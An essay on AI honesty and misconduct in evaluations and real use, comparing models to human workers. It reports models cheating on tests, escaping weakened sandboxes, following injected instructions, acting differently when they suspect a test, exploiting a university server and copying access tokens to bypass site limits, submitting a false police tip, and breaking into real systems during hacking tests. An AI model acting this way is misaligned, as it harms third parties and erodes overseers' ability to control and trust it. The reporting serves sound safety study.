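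All four models could presumably pass the same written ethics exam, yet one cheated almost eighty times as often as another. Judging by these tests, honesty varies too much between models for a general answer about AI to be of much use. A buyer has to assess each model individually, as an employer does with job applicants.

The same model's rate depends on who measures it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is the most honest model on CheatBench, cheating 11% of the time, while the runner-up cheats 39% of the time. A third set of tests appears in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic has also measured how often its models leave a sandbox, an environment that limits which files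 and networks an agent can reach. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results.

| Test | Rate for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Using files or passwords from outside a weakened sandbox | 3.3% |
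| Gray Swan's cheating test | 4.1% |
| CheatBench | 11% |
| peralice's unfinished benchmark | about 30% |

Opus 5.5's results varied across these tests because the temptations and the criteria for misconduct differed, not because its character changed. People also lie more in some laboratory games than in others.

Successive Anthropic models have used files or passwords from outside the sandbox less often, with the rate falling from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Rates were higher in the more tempting scenarios of *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which gave models routine jobs and left something useful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models went outside for it in a fifth to a third of cases, though once outside they did much less harm than earlier models. Simple measures, such as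 telling the model what the sandbox was for, cut the rate by up to 96%.

None of these tests has a human baseline. Fable's 4.1% doesn't show that it is more honest than people, roughly half of whom lie in laboratory dice games, because the human figure counts people who lied at all, while Fable's counts attempts by one model. The temptations also differ, since people lie for money and a model cheats for something like a good mark. A better comparison would be with office workers who find a colleague's password on a sticky note an hour before a deadline, many of whom would probably use it.

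A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants the rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent that had 20 chances a day and cheated on 4.1% of them would cheat about four times in a five-day week, and a million copies would cheat about four million times. Gray Swan also worries that a model that cheats when little is at stake will behave worse when the stakes are higher. That may be true, but these rates alone can't show it, and Cohn's wallet study suggests that temptation doesn't always work the way people expect.

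Gray Swan's tests also found a weakness that few employees have. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they had come from its owner. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A human assistant who found a line in a brochure telling her to email the company's accounts to a stranger would ignore it or call someone. An AI with good values can still be dangerous if it follows instructions from anyone who can add text to what it reads.

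### Knowing the rule and breaking it

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. It counted a model as cheating if the model went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly forbade. It never asked a model to cheat. An automated monitor checked each attempt but probably missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

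Every leading model that Britain's AI safety institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. People do both too, and they lie more readily when they can find an excuse.

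In a more serious case, Mythos 5 attacked the software of real people during one of the institute's tests in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less often.

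This is among the clearest gaps between moral understanding and conduct measured in an AI. The model could give the right answer about the harm, but that answer didn't control what it did next.

### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5's excuse points to a problem with all of these experiments, which is that models increasingly suspect that someone is testing them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and the suspicion would do no harm if the model behaved the same way regardless. The measured rate of bad behaviour is

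s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

where s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. If suspicion makes no difference, a measured rate of 3.1% is also the real one. At the other extreme, suppose that s is 0.96 and that the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious. It would then have to misbehave in about 78% of the remaining runs to produce the same 3.1%. Nobody thinks Mythos 5.2 is that bad, and the two figures come from different tests. But the measured rate is the same in both cases, so it can't tell us which one is closer to the truth.

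There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In Lynch's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that suspicion caused the difference. Peralice ran a better-controlled experiment, adding one line to the instructions to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. It was a quick study of one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

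Anthropic has measured how often suspicion of being tested seems to influence its models, but apparently not how much it changes their behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to one of its choices. The company didn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

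Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like the one that went wrong in July. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Reading a model's written reasoning would help to settle this, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

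People in experiments can also suspect that they are being tested, as the dispute over whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real shows. The hotel clerks who received Cohn's wallets didn't know they were being studied, which is one reason to trust that study more than most. Testers can try to build a similar covert test for an AI, but a model trained on descriptions of thousands of such tests is more likely to recognize one than a hotel clerk is.

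An AI can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Opus 4 behaved better when it thought it was in a test, but Mythos 5 thought its victims weren't real and treated that as permission to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. A model that uses a poor argument to excuse bad behaviour in a test could use the same argument outside one.

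## What AI systems in use have shown

Tests like these usually involve one copy of a model in a setting built for the test. In September 2026, two AI companies described large teams of agents working on real scientific problems, which gives some idea of what many fast agents can do together.

### Ten thousand agents and an equation

On September 1, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous maths questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and predict infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can, some 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model then took 17 hours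 to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. That is probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. Two other estimates start from the roughly 130 billion tokens the agents produced on this problem. One uses Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, and the other uses its figures for GPT-5's software tasks.

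| Way of counting | Working years |
|---|---|
| Number of agents times hours | up to 440 |
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought (8 a second) | about 2,300 |
| Tokens, at 100,000 to a million for each hour of a person's work | 65 to 650 |

The estimates vary widely, but even the lowest is longer than most people's working lives. The work was also cheap. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that, or about $15,000 for each of the 440 working years. OpenAI hasn't published what the model actually costs to run, but its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

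Trammell warned that copies tend to think alike and that somebody has to divide a problem before more workers can help. OpenAI's staff dealt with both difficulties. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave and others to prove that they can fail, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. Copies of one model can evidently explore different ideas when told to, but in this case people gave the instructions.

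We can't tell from this how much the number of agents alone contributed. The model was far better at mathematics than an average person, and a million average adults with a good library would not have found the proof in four days. A much smaller team had also done a good deal of the work already. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down too. That took about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years, and OpenAI gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Separating the effect of number from that of ability would require testing the same model on the same problem with ten agents, then a hundred, then ten thousand.

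How much the agents owed to people is also disputed. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that the two had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before the pair released it. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. OpenAI does accept that the rumours influenced its choice of problems.

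Anthropic gave a smaller example in September, when it said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. That is roughly 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years. A database search is much easier to divide among copies than a proof is, so the number of copies probably mattered more here, although an average person would not have known what to look for.

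Credit for this discovery is also disputed. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

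### Ordinary attacks in greater numbers

Attacks by criminals are better evidence about speed and number, because their methods were not especially clever. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to the computer security publication CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

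Suppose that one company in a thousand has left a well-known security hole open (the numbers are invented). A criminal who checks 20 companies a day by hand will find one about every 50 days. If his AI agents check 20,000 companies a day, they will find about 20 every day, even though neither he nor the agents have come up with anything new. In terms of the burglary example, the share of attempts that succeed is the same, but there are a thousand times as many attempts.

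Nippon.com reported in November that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. People think many of the October breaches involved AI, but the regulator's figures do not show which ones did, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning is evidence that people are attempting such attacks, but it gives little indication of how often they succeed.

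These attacks are the closest thing we have to real evidence that speed and number make a threat worse without greater intelligence. They are an imperfect test because an agent may also give an amateur the skills of a competent hacker, which creates a new attacker even if the methods are twenty years old. Some of the rise may therefore come from agents being better at hacking than their owners, rather than from speed or number.

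People also supplied the intent, so the attacks suggest that a model's owner can be the main source of danger. They don't show that a model would choose to rob anyone. A criminal who wants a hundred human helpers has to find a hundred people willing to break the law and keep quiet about it. Many of the people in Köbis's experiments refused to cheat on someone else's orders, while the models usually complied, and a criminal can try another model if one refuses.

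### What Claude did on real websites

Models have also misbehaved on real websites without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all from the company's own tests and internal work, including some on the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands on the server, where it then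 finished its calculations. Mythos 5 copied access tokens, which work like passwords, from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to get data that the public normally has to pay for. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had placed on their web tools to block attacks.

Other cases look more like clumsiness. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

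Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. It was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one of the pages was about an unsolved killing. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the contact fields blank. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and doing anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

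Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone, and the blank contact fields fit that explanation. But the police would have read the same words whatever the motive, and few adults would need to be told not to send practice messages to a murder tip line. If Anthropic is right, the model's failure was more like the driver not noticing that she had hit a car than like her deciding not to leave a note.

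The tip did no known damage. The police department's system marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police found no sign that anyone had broken into their computers. But Anthropic took 72 days to discover what had happened and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic has since ended the testing process responsible and added a check to future tests. A developer can correct every copy of a model at once, but only after it knows something has gone wrong.

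### Break-ins during hacking tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skill. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal impact and were much less serious than four earlier break-ins.

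The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, which draws on Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. In one session, an early model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more passwords, changed system settings and gained access to someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. But it found that Claude tended to dismiss or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to do harm to finish a task.

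Anthropic had earlier told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this, according to a critic whose complaints appear in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The faulty setup explains how the models got the opportunity, but not why they ignored the warning signs. If a director told an actor that every shop on a street was part of the film set, we could forgive the actor for breaking the first window, but less easily for carrying on after he had seen customers inside.

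Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment without any such mistake. They used a previously unknown flaw to get out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

This evidence doesn't give us a rate of misconduct per task. Anthropic's October report lists cases but not the number of tasks its models did, and a dozen bad acts would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might be reassuring in a billion. The company published some totals for the four break-ins, but the rate depends almost entirely on which total we use.

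| What we count | Total | Break-ins found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet | 141,006 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that a first scan flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All the transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

Although the last rate is the most reassuring, it is the least useful because the wider search included many tasks in which the model had no chance to break into anything. We need to know how many times a model had a real opportunity to break in and some reason to do so.

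We also need to know how many cases the searches missed. Anthropic's first search overlooked a break-in from January 2026, which the company found only in August. But no employer has searched 481 million records of its staff's work for misconduct, so people's minor violations are much more likely than a model's to go undetected.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring will reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that looks for attempts to probe or escape from a test. When the check finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

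### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. It argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affected everything they did. It thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the flaws it knew about, but was less sure they would stop a model that was severely misaligned throughout. It also accepted that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

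Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

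The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics still doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation.

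Anthropic has conceded part of METR's point about monitoring. In its October 26 stock market filing, the company said its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, IBTimes UK reports. It has also given METR wide access to staff and transcripts for a separate investigation of the break-ins.

If METR is right, the risk was low without anyone having to rely on the models' values, so it is weak evidence of whether those values are good or bad. Most people are no threat to civilisation for much the same reason, but their abilities don't grow much from year to year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up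 AI research.
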